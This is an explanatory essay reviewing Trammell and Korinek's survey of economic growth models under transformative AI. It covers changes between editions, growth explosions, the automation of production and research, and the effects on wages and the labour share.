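# "Economic Growth under Transformative AI": Trammell and Korinek's survey of growth models

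## What does the survey claim, and which convention of growth theory does it question?

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, surveys economic theory on how artificial intelligence could affect growth, wages and the division of income between workers and the owners of capital. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia. Trammell was a graduate student at Oxford when the survey's first edition came out in 2020, and had moved to Stanford by the time it was heavily revised in 2025. In the October 2023 edition, their central claim is that many ordinary models of the economy allow a change of growth regime, meaning a lasting change in the pattern of growth. Growth could settle at a much higher rate or keep accelerating. Trammell and Korinek argue that most economists had passed over these cases out of professional habit, since nothing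 in the models rules them out.

### The growth theory behind the claim

Growth theory starts from a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. In its simplest form, Y = F(K, L), output Y depends on capital K (machines, buildings, computers) and labour L. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, so that doubling both inputs doubles output. They also assume competitive markets, in which each input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. Under these assumptions, wages and capital income add up to total output. The labour share is the fraction that goes to wages. In the first edition of *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) put the capital share of the developed world at about a third, which leaves about two thirds for labour.

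The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily machines can replace workers. It is the percentage by which buyers raise the relative quantity of an input when its relative price falls by 1 percent. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero because people buy them in equal numbers whatever the prices. Inputs with an elasticity below one are gross complements, and the scarcer one limits output. Inputs with an elasticity above one are gross substitutes, and the more plentiful one can drive growth alone. When the elasticity is exactly one, the Cobb-Douglas case, each input keeps a fixed share of income.

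The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour also affects how income is divided between them. If the elasticity is one half, a 1 percent rise in the relative quantity of capital cuts its relative price by 2 percent, so the owners of capital receive a smaller share of income even though they own more capital.

In 1957 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor described two regularities in American and British data from the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century. Output per person grew at a roughly constant rate, and labour's share of income was roughly constant. Other industrial countries showed the same pattern, which held for decades afterwards, and economists came to expect any credible growth model to reproduce these "Kaldor facts".

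Growth models usually produce steady growth with a stable labour share by combining gross complements with technology that makes each worker more productive. Without such technology, each machine added to a fixed workforce raises output by less than the last, until output per person stops rising. If technology, B, multiplies the effectiveness of labour and grows at 2 percent a year, then effective labour, BL, the capital stock and output can all grow at 2 percent, provided people save enough. The ratio of capital to effective labour then stays constant, and so does the labour share. Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1961 that lasting growth of output per person and wages in this framework requires labour-augmenting technology.

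### One change of regime already

Trammell and Korinek contrast the Kaldor facts with a longer record. In the 2023 edition they plot American output per person since 1820 on a logarithmic scale, on which constant growth appears as a straight line, and the American series is close to one. The line for world output per person since 1500 gradually steepens as one country after another industrialises. According to the 2020 edition, the Industrial Revolution raised global growth from near zero to somewhat over 2 percent a year.

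The record for the labour share is much thinner. Estimates for the distant past are difficult to make and show no clear trend, so the historical argument bears on the first Kaldor fact and hardly at all on the second. Trammell and Korinek do not offer either chart as a forecast. They conclude only that near-constant growth is "not a fact of nature", which is about as much as the evidence supports. One precedent, or two if the invention of agriculture counts, is enough to show that growth regimes can change, but not to estimate how often they do.

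Even an important invention may not change the growth regime. Economists call steam power, electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies because most industries ended up using them. Growth in the United States has been stable at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, as Charles Jones notes in his 2026 essay *AI and Our Economic Future*. Electrification and the computer both arrived during that period. They may have helped sustain growth, but neither produced a lasting increase in its rate.

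In the 2020 edition, Trammell and Korinek draw the contrast with broadband rather than electricity. They object that forecasters who project AI's effect from comparable past technologies rule out in advance the possibility that it will resemble the Industrial Revolution more than it resembles faster internet connections. They also distrust forecasts based on research budgets, because the cost of the Manhattan Project was a poor guide to the importance of the atomic bomb. The 2023 edition adds a more specific difference, that AI could automate research and development itself, which no earlier technology has done.

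Other economists see AI as a continuation of earlier automation. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in the 2019 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, trace that automation back at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny through electricity to computer chips. They favour this view because it lets them use past experience to constrain their models. Even so, growth in those models can explode once machines take over the last tasks. Charles Jones, one of the three, now thinks there is a case that this time is different. He writes in the working-paper version of the 2026 essay that automating intelligence arguably has broader effects than electricity or semiconductors.

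### Two kinds of growth explosion

Trammell and Korinek borrow two definitions of extreme growth from Aghion and colleagues. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. An example is an economy whose growth rate keeps doubling every thirty years, from 2 percent to 4 to 8 to 16. In a Type II explosion, output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. Mathematicians call that point a singularity and this kind of growth hyperbolic, but popular writers have used "singularity" for both types. Aghion and colleagues read the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge as predicting a Type II event, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity around 2045, as predicting Type I.

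The 2023 edition gives a worked example of Type II. In a model where research improves technology, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The example sets β to −1, so that each advance makes the next one easier, and fixes research effort so that technology's growth rate equals its level, B. If technology doubles in the first period, its growth rate doubles too, so the second doubling takes half a period, the third a quarter, and the fourth an eighth. The intervals 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … sum to 2, so infinitely many doublings occur within two periods.

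The exact solution is B = 1/(2 − t), which equals ½ at t = 0, 1 at t = 1, 2 at t = 1.5 and 4 at t = 1.75, and goes to infinity as t approaches 2. If the technology that makes capital more productive follows a similar path, output also goes to infinity at t = 2. The thirty-year example behaves differently because its intervals never shrink.

In the 2020 edition, Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that no economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. They write that basic physics rules out a Type II explosion, but that it equally rules out exponential growth that lasts forever. The impossibility of infinite output is therefore no special objection to explosive models, since the standard model's eternal 2 percent growth is also impossible. The practical question is whether growth could follow the explosive path for a while, and how far it would get before land, energy or some other limit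 stopped it.

### The norm of constant growth

In the conclusion to the 2023 edition, Trammell and Korinek write that economists pay little attention to cases of transformative growth because of a "widespread norm". The norm is to study only those cases of a model that fit the first Kaldor fact, meaning that growth stays close to a fixed rate in the long run. They argue that there is no shortage of mechanisms for transformative growth "once we allow ourselves to look for them".

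Their example is the chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, which is a telling choice, because they regard it as the work that takes the growth potential of AI most seriously. Trammell went further in The Unjournal's evaluation of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, calling it the best economics paper published to date on its subject. In the passage at issue, Aghion and colleagues let capital and human researchers combine to produce new ideas, and work through the possible elasticities between them. With an elasticity above one, researchers are no longer a necessary input. Incomes then become infinite in finite time under fairly general conditions. This, they say, is one reason why an elasticity below one "is the natural case to consider", and they keep to it for the rest of their section on research. (The 2023 edition garbles the quotation, with a bracketed "gross substitutes" where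 the original has an elasticity below one, the opposite case. The 2020 edition has it right.)

Trammell and Korinek take this as choosing an assumption for the sake of its conclusion. A more charitable reading is that Aghion and colleagues are drawing an inference from evidence. They add that the explosion would happen "even without any automation". Capital has been accumulating for two centuries and growth has not exploded, so the elasticity in research has presumably been below one. This is a good inference about the past, but it does not tell us what the elasticity will be once machines can do research unaided, which is the point in dispute. The criticism therefore applies to economists who use the Kaldor facts to screen models of the future, but not to those who use them to test models of the past.

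The survey's criticism is also a little hard on this chapter, because in the next section Aghion and colleagues explicitly set the Kaldor facts aside and work through four examples of how a singularity could come about. The norm was evidently a default that economists could depart from when they wished.

The 2020 edition (current text dated 3 February 2023) already contains the complaint, along with an argument about the burden of proof. Growth has sped up over the very long run. If theorists had a compelling reason to think this trend was about to end permanently, everyone should dismiss the explosive scenarios, but the models of AI provide no such reason. A sceptic can reply that 150 years of steady growth at the technological frontier, through several waves of automation, is also evidence. The weight of that evidence depends on whether the next wave would leave people anything essential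 to do.

### Method, and what a list of possibilities is worth

Trammell and Korinek simplify models by many economists and rewrite them in a common notation, so that a reader can see which assumption produces which result. The economy makes a single good, which stands for everything people consume or invest. People usually save a constant fraction of output, and everyone has a job. AI usually enters as a change in a parameter rather than as a separate object: the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises above one, machines become able to do a larger fraction of tasks, or capital becomes an input to research. Trammell and Korinek then work out what growth, wages and the labour share tend towards as time goes to infinity.

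Such limits don't show when the changes would happen, and they describe little of the transition. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models only the years from 2026 to 2030, including the unemployment of displaced workers. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. An economy could see an increase that small by 2030 and still have a growth explosion in the long run.

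The 2023 edition ends its analysis with a table of 25 scenarios. AI can raise the long-run growth rate in 20 of them, nine of which are growth explosions, five of Type I and four of Type II. In one of the other five, growth slows because AI weakens the incentive to innovate. In the remaining four, the growth rate does not change, though the level of output rises or falls in some of them.

The count of 20 out of 25 doesn't imply a probability of 80 percent, because Trammell and Korinek looked for transformative scenarios, and another author could get a different count by splitting or merging rows. The models also share assumptions, such as the constant saving rate, so if one of these is wrong, many rows fail together. Most importantly, each row describes what follows if a condition holds, for example if capital becomes a gross substitute for labour, and most of the uncertainty about the future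 is about whether such conditions will hold. Existing estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one, in the range where growth stays constant.

Trammell and Korinek say in a footnote that they do not offer an overall assessment of probabilities, and they refer readers who want one to a review by the forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. But in the abstract of the same edition they write that sufficiently advanced AI is "likely to deliver both effects", apparently meaning the speed-up from automated production and the further speed-up from automated research. The body of the survey supports only the weaker claim that both effects are easy to generate in standard models.

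### How the claims changed between editions

Oxford's Global Priorities Institute published the 2020 edition as a guide. Trammell and Korinek wrote it for people without a background in macroeconomics, according to Hear This Idea's *Phil Trammell on Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2021), the page for a podcast interview. The October 2023 edition, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, covers much the same models in the same order. In September 2025 the authors replaced it with a version for economists that is less than half as long.

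The 2025 revision changes the definition of transformative AI. In the 2023 version, AI was transformative if it broke one or both of the Kaldor facts, so ending constant growth was one way to meet the definition. Trammell and Korinek now reserve the term for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. They now have to show that the labour share falls and how much growth accelerates, and they say that both results follow "under almost any standard assumptions".

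Trammell and Korinek are more confident about the effects of automating production than about those of automating research. They say that fully automating production alone would "robustly" raise the growth rate by a large amount and lower the labour share. Automating research would hasten the transformation but might not bring it about by itself, chiefly because ideas may get harder to find faster than automated researchers can multiply. They decline to put probabilities on particular scenarios, but they write that rapid growth with a collapsing labour share "will likely prevail at some point". They reason that rising wages must eventually make it profitable to build machines that can do all work, if such machines are possible at any price.

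In the later version, Trammell and Korinek drop the passage on the norm of constant growth. They keep the historical argument, now describing constant growth as "a recent historical anomaly", but no longer accuse economists of avoiding the subject. Their criticism is narrower: economists modelling AI have concentrated on production and neglected research. They suggest this is partly because production is better understood and partly because the work automated has historically been low-skilled.

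The survey appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, and the NBER's page for it lists that article as the published version. Trammell and Korinek's abstract on that page matches the 2025 revision almost word for word. Both use "robustly" for production and include the warning that automating research "may not produce it in isolation".

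## When does automating production end constant growth?

Constant growth ends, in most of the models the survey covers, once machines can replace workers so well that a growing stock of them no longer runs short of people to work with. In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek begin with the extreme case, perfect substitution:

Y = AK + BL

Here K is the stock of machines and L is a fixed number of workers. Each machine produces A units of output a year, and each worker produces B. The economy's single good can also be used as a machine, so one machine can build A new machines a year.

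Suppose people save a fraction s of output and turn it into machines. Next year's stock is then K + s(AK + BL). The labour term stays put while the machine term grows, so after a while the yearly addition is close to sAK and the stock grows at the rate sA. Output grows at that rate too, because machines now produce almost all of it. If people save 20 percent and a machine produces half its own value each year, growth approaches 10 percent a year with no new technology and no extra workers. (This ignores wear and tear on the machines.)

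The labour share is BL/(AK + BL). If machines and workers start out producing equal amounts, it is one half. When machine output has grown ninefold, it is one tenth, and it keeps falling towards zero even though no worker's wage has been cut. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect AI software to grow faster than the hardware it runs on. After full automation, physical capital such as computing power and robots would then be the scarce input, and its owners' share of income would rise towards one.

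If A also rises, the growth rate sA rises with it. In the example, doubling A raises growth from 10 to 20 percent, and doubling it again raises growth to 40 percent. This is a Type I growth explosion. Trammell and Korinek think A would rise, because inventors work on what is profitable. While workers are the bottleneck, that means making them more productive, but it shifts to improving machines once machines can produce without workers.

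Less saving could in principle prevent this explosion in growth. The 2023 edition of Trammell and Korinek includes a model by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff in which young workers do all the saving. Robots lower their wages, so investment drops and output eventually falls. But people who live on capital income tend to save more than wage earners, so shifting income towards them should, if anything, speed up growth. The 2025 revision adds that saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent the explosion unless people become ever less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer.

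### Imperfect substitutes and expensive robots

Following William Nordhaus, Trammell and Korinek show in the 2023 edition that machines don't have to be perfect substitutes for workers to have this effect, as long as the elasticity of substitution between them stays permanently above one. Long-run growth is the smaller of sA and the growth rate of labour-augmenting technology while machines and workers are gross complements, and the larger of the two once they are gross substitutes. The switch therefore speeds up growth only if sA is larger, which requires reasonably productive machines and enough saving.

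The 2025 revision argues that rising wages will eventually make all-purpose robots profitable. This doesn't require the robots to improve, only that their price in units of output stays constant while wages grow. In Trammell and Korinek's model, with capital's share of income at one third, firms start to build robots when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. For a hypothetical economy with $200,000 of capital per worker and robots that cost $1.6 million each, capital per worker has to quadruple first, which takes about 70 years at 2 percent growth. After that, an extra robot competes directly with an extra worker, and growth proceeds as under perfect substitution.

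Much depends on the price of robots staying fixed. If building robots takes human work that machines can't do, their price rises with wages. Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray, whose model Trammell and Korinek simplify in the 2023 edition, identified the key condition: with ample capital, one more robot used to make robots must yield more than one robot. If this condition fails and there is no other technical progress, output reaches a ceiling and nearly all income goes to the human workers still needed to make robots.

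The 2025 revision also describes a case in which machines can make more machines without human labour, but consumer goods require both machines and labour, combined in a Cobb-Douglas production function. Consumption can then grow very fast while labour keeps a constant share of the income from producing consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly one.

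In a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, growth jumps from 4.3 to 45 percent a year once robots are cheap enough to use. The 2023 edition of Trammell and Korinek's survey presents the model with a Cobb-Douglas production function that combines equipment, labour and land. The human workforce and land are fixed, people save a constant share of output, and capital can serve as either equipment or robots. The cost of effective capital halves every two years, which Hanson took as a cautious version of Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing.

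That last assumption is strong because it applies the progress of computer chips to all capital, including the bodies of robots. In the survey's simplified version of the model, growth before and after the switch is proportional to the pace of technology. If costs halved every twenty years, instead of every two as under Moore's law, growth would still rise about tenfold, but from about 0.4 to about 4.5 percent. The 45 percent figure therefore depends on Moore's law.

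### Land, energy and other fixed inputs

The growth rate in Hanson's model settles down because land is fixed. Many critics of explosive growth go further and expect scarce natural resources to stop growth altogether. In theory they could be right. If land or energy is in fixed supply and is a gross complement to everything else, output eventually hits a limit, and the owners of the fixed resource end up with nearly all income.

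Trammell and Korinek reply in the 2025 revision that this limit is probably far off. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and that share is not noticeably rising. Humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the earth's surface, and the rare-earth metals used in electronics are widespread in the crust, though at low concentrations. They still think resource limits will probably slow growth somewhat, so they assume the Cobb-Douglas case.

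Growth then settles at g_A/(1 − ᾱ), where g_A is the growth rate of a technology that raises the productivity of all inputs together, and ᾱ is the share of income going to inputs that can accumulate. Growth exceeds g_A because better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes capital, and the extra capital raises output again. If g_A is 1 percent and only capital can accumulate, with 33 percent of income, growth is 1/0.67, or about 1.5 percent a year. If machines can replace workers, the accumulable share rises to 95 percent and growth is 1/0.05, or 20 percent a year. This is more than ten times the old rate, but the fixed supply of land keeps growth constant instead of accelerating without limit.

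The result is very sensitive to the resource share. Growth would be 5 percent a year with a share of 20 percent, and only 2 percent with a share of 50 percent. Today's low share is weak evidence about an economy with vastly more machines, and Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that energy is a strong complement to other inputs over short periods, but less so over long ones. The sunlight comparison is also less reassuring if growth is fast. If energy use grew in step with output, a five-thousandfold margin would last about 430 years at 2 percent growth but only about 47 at 20 percent, though that is still long enough for a transformation.

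### Automation one task at a time

Machines have been taking over human work for two centuries without ending constant growth, and a theory of automation has to explain why. Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, which Aghion and colleagues take as their starting point, treats production as a set of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. In its simplest form, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, and growth is g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology and α is the share of tasks that are automated. Every wave of automation should then have raised both growth and the capital share, but this did not happen.

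Aghion and colleagues resolve the conflict by making the tasks gross complements. Let b be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, and let one machine or one worker supply one unit of a task. If machines are plentiful, they do all of the automatable tasks, with K/b machines on each, and people crowd into the others, with L/(1 − b) workers on each. With an elasticity of one half between tasks, output is

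Y = 1 / (b²/K + (1 − b)²/L)

As K becomes very large, the first term vanishes and output approaches L/(1 − b)². Automation therefore acts as labour-augmenting technology. Halving the remaining human tasks quadruples potential output. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year. People would still do 37 percent of their original tasks after a century and 13 percent after two, with growth still near 2 percent and a stable labour share. Near-complete automation is thus compatible with the Kaldor facts.

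Complete automation ends constant growth. With no human tasks left, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, and growth depends on sA, the saving rate times the level of technology. This change can come slightly before every task is automated, because the growth formula for partial automation holds only if there are at least as many machines per automated task as workers per human task. When machines can do 95 percent of tasks, that requires at least 19 machines for every worker. If tasks become automatable faster than the supply of machines grows to meet this requirement, people keep doing some tasks that machines could do, and an extra machine replaces a worker. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh showed in 2024 that an economy that remains short of machines in this way follows the perfect-substitution path.

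### Weak links

Charles Jones has made the fullest case that this end point is a long way off. In his 2026 essay, he accepts that automating intelligence may well accelerate growth, but expects "weak links" to delay most of the gains. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The weak-link idea builds on Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, partly inspired by the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

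With his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti, Jones has put numbers on the argument. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some set of tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a fraction x of GDP and the elasticity between tasks is ε, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − x))^(ε/(1 − ε))

Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so with an elasticity of one half, free and unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. For all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, the gain is about 18 percent at an elasticity of 0.3. The published version of Jones's essay has a similar figure, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. In that version, replacing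 all cognitive labour adds 19 percent to GDP if that labour makes up half of all inputs. The formula above gives the same result with an elasticity of 0.2.

These are one-off gains, and their size depends heavily on the elasticity. For the same third of GDP, the gain is 50 percent if the elasticity is one half and 238 percent if it is three quarters. Nobody has measured the elasticity between the tasks that AI will do and those it will leave to people.

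Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87 percent of their later growth in total factor productivity (output growth that more capital and labour do not explain), even with better machines for the tasks already automated. This is good support for the task model, but the inputs are shaky because ChatGPT estimated which tasks firms had automated and when. With its automation rates halved, the estimate of how much faster machine productivity grew than human productivity in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's estimates the key "weak link" in their results.

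Jones and Tonetti simulate two scenarios, both of which also automate research. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If such tasks exist, growth eventually drops to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a percent a year. In the slower scenario, income follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not full automation eventually arrives, so decades of steady growth would be very weak evidence about whether the growth regime will change.

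Jones and the survey agree that fully automating production ends constant growth, but they differ over how long people will remain necessary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Bayesian Investor cites a fastest path of 13 percent growth by 2040 from Jones and Tonetti's paper but expects at least 30 percent, on the view that robots will match people at general labour by about 2030. The disagreement depends almost entirely on that date, which the post supports mainly by extending the trend in cognitive benchmarks to physical work. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects instead that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve machines across all tasks at once, whereas real firms would aim their research at whichever task was holding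 up production.

Full automation may also be far off because people keep taking on new tasks, such as web development, which didn't exist in 1950. In the 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek agree that measuring how quickly AI takes over today's catalogued tasks may therefore seriously underestimate the distance to full automation. But they argue that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, and that machines with all of those abilities could do any new task a person could do.

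I find no gap in this argument as far as ability goes, but some work is valuable because a person does it.

Korinek suggests childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. If people spend more and more of their income on these, GDP statistics may not show the change of regime. GDP growth weights each good by its share of spending, and Trammell (2025) shows that it can slow even while productive capacity greatly accelerates.

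### What happens to wages

Wages don't necessarily fall when the labour share goes to zero, because a tiny share of an enormous output can still be a lot. The table shows the 2025 revision's long-run results when machines are gross substitutes for workers and new technology improves only the machines. The labour share goes to zero in every row.

| Inputs | Growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour, imperfect substitutes | Rate keeps rising | Rise ever faster |
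| Capital and labour, perfect substitutes | Rate keeps rising | Stagnate |
| The same plus a fixed resource, imperfect substitutes | Higher constant rate | May rise or fall |
| The same plus a fixed resource, perfect substitutes | Higher constant rate | Fall towards zero |

In the first row, people remain slightly different from machines, which makes their labour more valuable as machines become abundant. Wages rise in proportion to output raised to the power 1/ε. If the elasticity ε is 2, a hundredfold rise in output raises wages tenfold, while the labour share falls to a tenth of its former level. Trammell and Korinek compare the robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same mix of skills as locals leave wages unchanged once the capital stock has grown to match, while those with different skills raise locals' total wages, although locals with the most similar skills may lose.

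A fixed resource such as land makes things worse for workers, because they have to share it with machines. But if resources receive 5 percent of income, wages still rise unless machines and workers are very close substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of at least 20.

Wages can also fall without any shortage of land. Suppose capital can go either into robots that work alone or into equipment for human workers. Better robots draw capital away from the equipment, which makes workers less productive. If a third of the income from production that uses human workers goes to the owners of equipment, wages rise only if the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as robots do.

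Korinek and Suh fitted a task model to macroeconomic data in 2024 and let the automated fraction of tasks rise to 100 percent by a finite date. Wages first rise, then fall and stagnate at a low level. Korinek also co-wrote this survey, in which he and Trammell consider the initial rise robust because partial automation makes the remaining human work more productive. They are less sure of the fall. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, past output fits the formula 1/(1/AK + 1/BL). It fits equally well if the labour term is a/(aBL), for any positive number a, since a cancels out, so data from before full automation cannot show which version is right. But when machines and workers become perfect substitutes, the first version implies a wage of B and the second a wage of a²B. The second wage is four times the first if a is 2, and a quarter of it if a is one half.

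## When does automating research produce a singularity?

When machines can do research, better technology raises output, the extra output pays for more machines, and those machines improve technology further. This loop can lead to a singularity, or Type II explosion, only if the supply of research effort grows fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek expect that automating research alone, with people still needed in production, would probably have a moderate effect on long-run growth. They also think it has a better chance of producing more explosive growth than automating production does when technology advances at a steady pace.

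### The research equation

The 2025 revision uses a semi-endogenous growth model, a type that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

g_A ∝ A^(−β) L^λ

Here A is the level of technology, g_A is its growth rate, and ∝ means "is proportional to". L is the size of the workforce, and researchers are a constant fraction of it. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to more researchers. λ is below one if researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

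Suppose λ is 2/3 and β is 2. Eight times as many researchers then make technology grow four times as fast, but each doubling of technology cuts its growth rate to a quarter. The economy therefore needs eight times as many researchers after each doubling to keep technology growing at the same rate.

Technology grows at a steady rate when the two effects cancel, which happens when g_A = (λ/β)g_L, where g_L is the population growth rate. Without population growth, technology keeps improving, but more and more slowly. The model fits the past century, when the number of researchers grew greatly and frontier technology advanced at a roughly constant rate.

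### Machines as researchers

Now let machines do all the research while production still needs people. Output is then roughly proportional to AL, and the capital stock K grows in line with output. Replacing L with K in the research equation gives

g_A ∝ A^(−β) K^λ ∝ A^(λ−β) L^λ

When research is automated, each improvement in technology makes the next one harder to find but also lets the economy build more machines to look for it. If λ equals β, a fixed population can sustain constant growth. If λ is larger, growth is hyperbolic. With λ at 2/3 and β at 1/2, for example, each doubling of technology raises its growth rate by about 12 percent, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then occur in a finite time, about nine times the length of the first.

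The best-known estimate is far from this case. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/β at about 1/3, so technology has grown about a third as fast as the research effort behind it. At that ratio, automating research can't sustain even constant growth unless the population grows. With a growing population, automation raises long-run growth from (λ/β)g_L to g_L λ/(β − λ), or from one third to one half of the population growth rate. If the population grew at 1 percent a year, technology growth would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

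The transition could still be dramatic. The 2025 revision uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of these chips had doubled about every ten months for six years, and five more years at that pace would multiply it by 64. At a λ/β of 1/3, a 64-fold increase in research effort eventually makes technology four times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, even before counting the feedback from higher output. At an ordinary growth rate of 2 percent a year, a fourfold advance takes about 70 years.

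People would still have to build the chips, so their labour would eventually limit the acceleration. But information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2 percent of American GDP, so its production could expand a lot first. Trammell and Korinek add that the acceleration, though temporary in the model, could be permanent in practice if it brings forward the automation of production.

### Is one third the right number?

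The estimate of 1/3 is for research by people across the whole economy. The 2025 revision lists several reasons the figure for AI could be higher.

Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that the average ability of researchers fell as a larger share of the population went into research, so headcounts overstate the growth in research effort. Correcting for this raises λ/β to about 3/5. The correction matters for AI because a developer can run many copies of its best model without losing quality. Automating research would then raise long-run growth from 0.6 to 1.5 times population growth, a much larger gain than without the correction, but growth would still not explode.

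For semiconductors, λ/β is about 5. Chip efficiency doubled roughly every 18 months, while the industry's research workforce grew one fifth as fast. For AI software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than software efficiency, so λ/β comes out above 1. Better software also lets the same chips run more virtual researchers. If the estimate is right, their number could explode without better hardware or growth in the rest of the economy.

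Both of these figures may be too high. The calculation attributes all of the chip industry's progress to its own staff, though the industry has presumably benefited from advances made elsewhere. AI researchers have likewise had rapidly growing amounts of computing power for experiments, which may account for some of the progress attributed to them. A ratio above 1 in software also doesn't establish that growth would explode across the whole economy, since ideas in medicine or construction could still get harder to find at the usual rate, even with a vast number of virtual researchers.

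AI might also change the exponents. Human research can expand only by adding separate brains, which communicate slowly, whereas computing power can go into larger, well-integrated systems, which might raise λ. Ajay Agrawal and colleagues suggest that ideas get harder to find partly because a person can consider only so many existing ideas at once. Larger models that could search larger combinations would therefore lower β. Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes an estimate of how much the exponent would change.

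### Automating production as well

So far capital has helped production only by keeping pace with labour. Suppose instead that output is proportional to AK^α, where α is capital's share of income and A now raises the productivity of all inputs. The population is constant. Because capital grows in proportion to output, K ∝ AK^α, which gives

K ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

Putting this into the equation for automated research gives

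g_A ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Growth is hyperbolic if the exponent is positive, that is, if λ/β > 1 − α. This condition is easier to meet than λ > β because better technology now raises output both directly and through the extra capital that people buy with the added output.

With λ/β at 1/3, α must exceed 2/3. In the earlier example, where λ = 2/3 and β = 2, keeping technology growing at the same rate takes eight times the research effort after each doubling. If α is 1/3, roughly its value today, a doubling of technology raises the capital stock only 2.8 times, and growth slows by half. If α is exactly 2/3, the capital stock rises eightfold and growth stays constant. Above 2/3, the capital stock rises more than eightfold and growth accelerates without limit. Machines' share of income from production would thus have to double, which is still far from full automation. At Ekerdt and Wu's ratio of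 3/5, α would have to exceed only 2/5, not far above today's level.

The condition is stricter if machines do only part of the research. If they contribute half of the research input, in the Cobb-Douglas sense, λ/2 replaces λ. The capital share in production then has to exceed 5/6 if λ/β is 1/3.

Once production is fully automated, α is 1 and the condition holds for any β, however large. The capital stock then grows at the rate sA, where s is the saving rate, even if technology stands still. Research effort therefore never stops growing, and technology keeps improving. Over time, its growth rate approaches

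g_A = A × λs/(1 + β)

A growth rate proportional to the level of technology produced the singularity in the survey's worked example of a Type II explosion. A higher β delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it. Suppose λ is 2/3, people save 20 percent of output, and each machine produces half its own value a year. An economy already on this path would reach the singularity in 45 years if β is 2, and in 90 years if β is 5.

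A fixed supply of land holds growth constant when technology progresses steadily, but it need not do so when research is automated. If land earns 5 percent of income, α can reach 95 percent, and λ/β has to exceed only 0.05. If λ/β is 1/3, the condition is met as long as machines contribute more than 15 percent of the research input.

A resource that is a gross complement to everything else is a more serious obstacle. Its share of income rises as machines multiply, until output can grow only as fast as people or machines find ways to use the resource more efficiently. If λ is below β, growth then slows even though machines do all the work. If λ/β is 1/3, the slowdown would begin only after the resource's share of income passed one third, which is far above today's level. The 2025 revision therefore predicts a substantial period of accelerating growth first. A finite stock of possible technologies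 would also end the acceleration, because β would rise without bound as the stock ran out.

This kind of feedback has some historical support. In a 1993 paper on a million years of population growth, Michael Kremer used essentially the same model with people in place of machines. More people produced more ideas, better technology fed more people, and population growth sped up along an arguably near-hyperbolic path. That loop ended when population stopped rising in line with output. Automation would restore it, since machines, unlike people, can multiply as fast as output allows.

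### Hardware, software and spillovers

A single λ/β for the whole economy ignores differences between sectors, and AI research draws on several sectors. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, including Korinek (2026), model research as a network in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. The model has a technological loop between research sectors and an economic loop in which higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if the combined strength of the two loops exceeds the drag from ideas getting harder to find.

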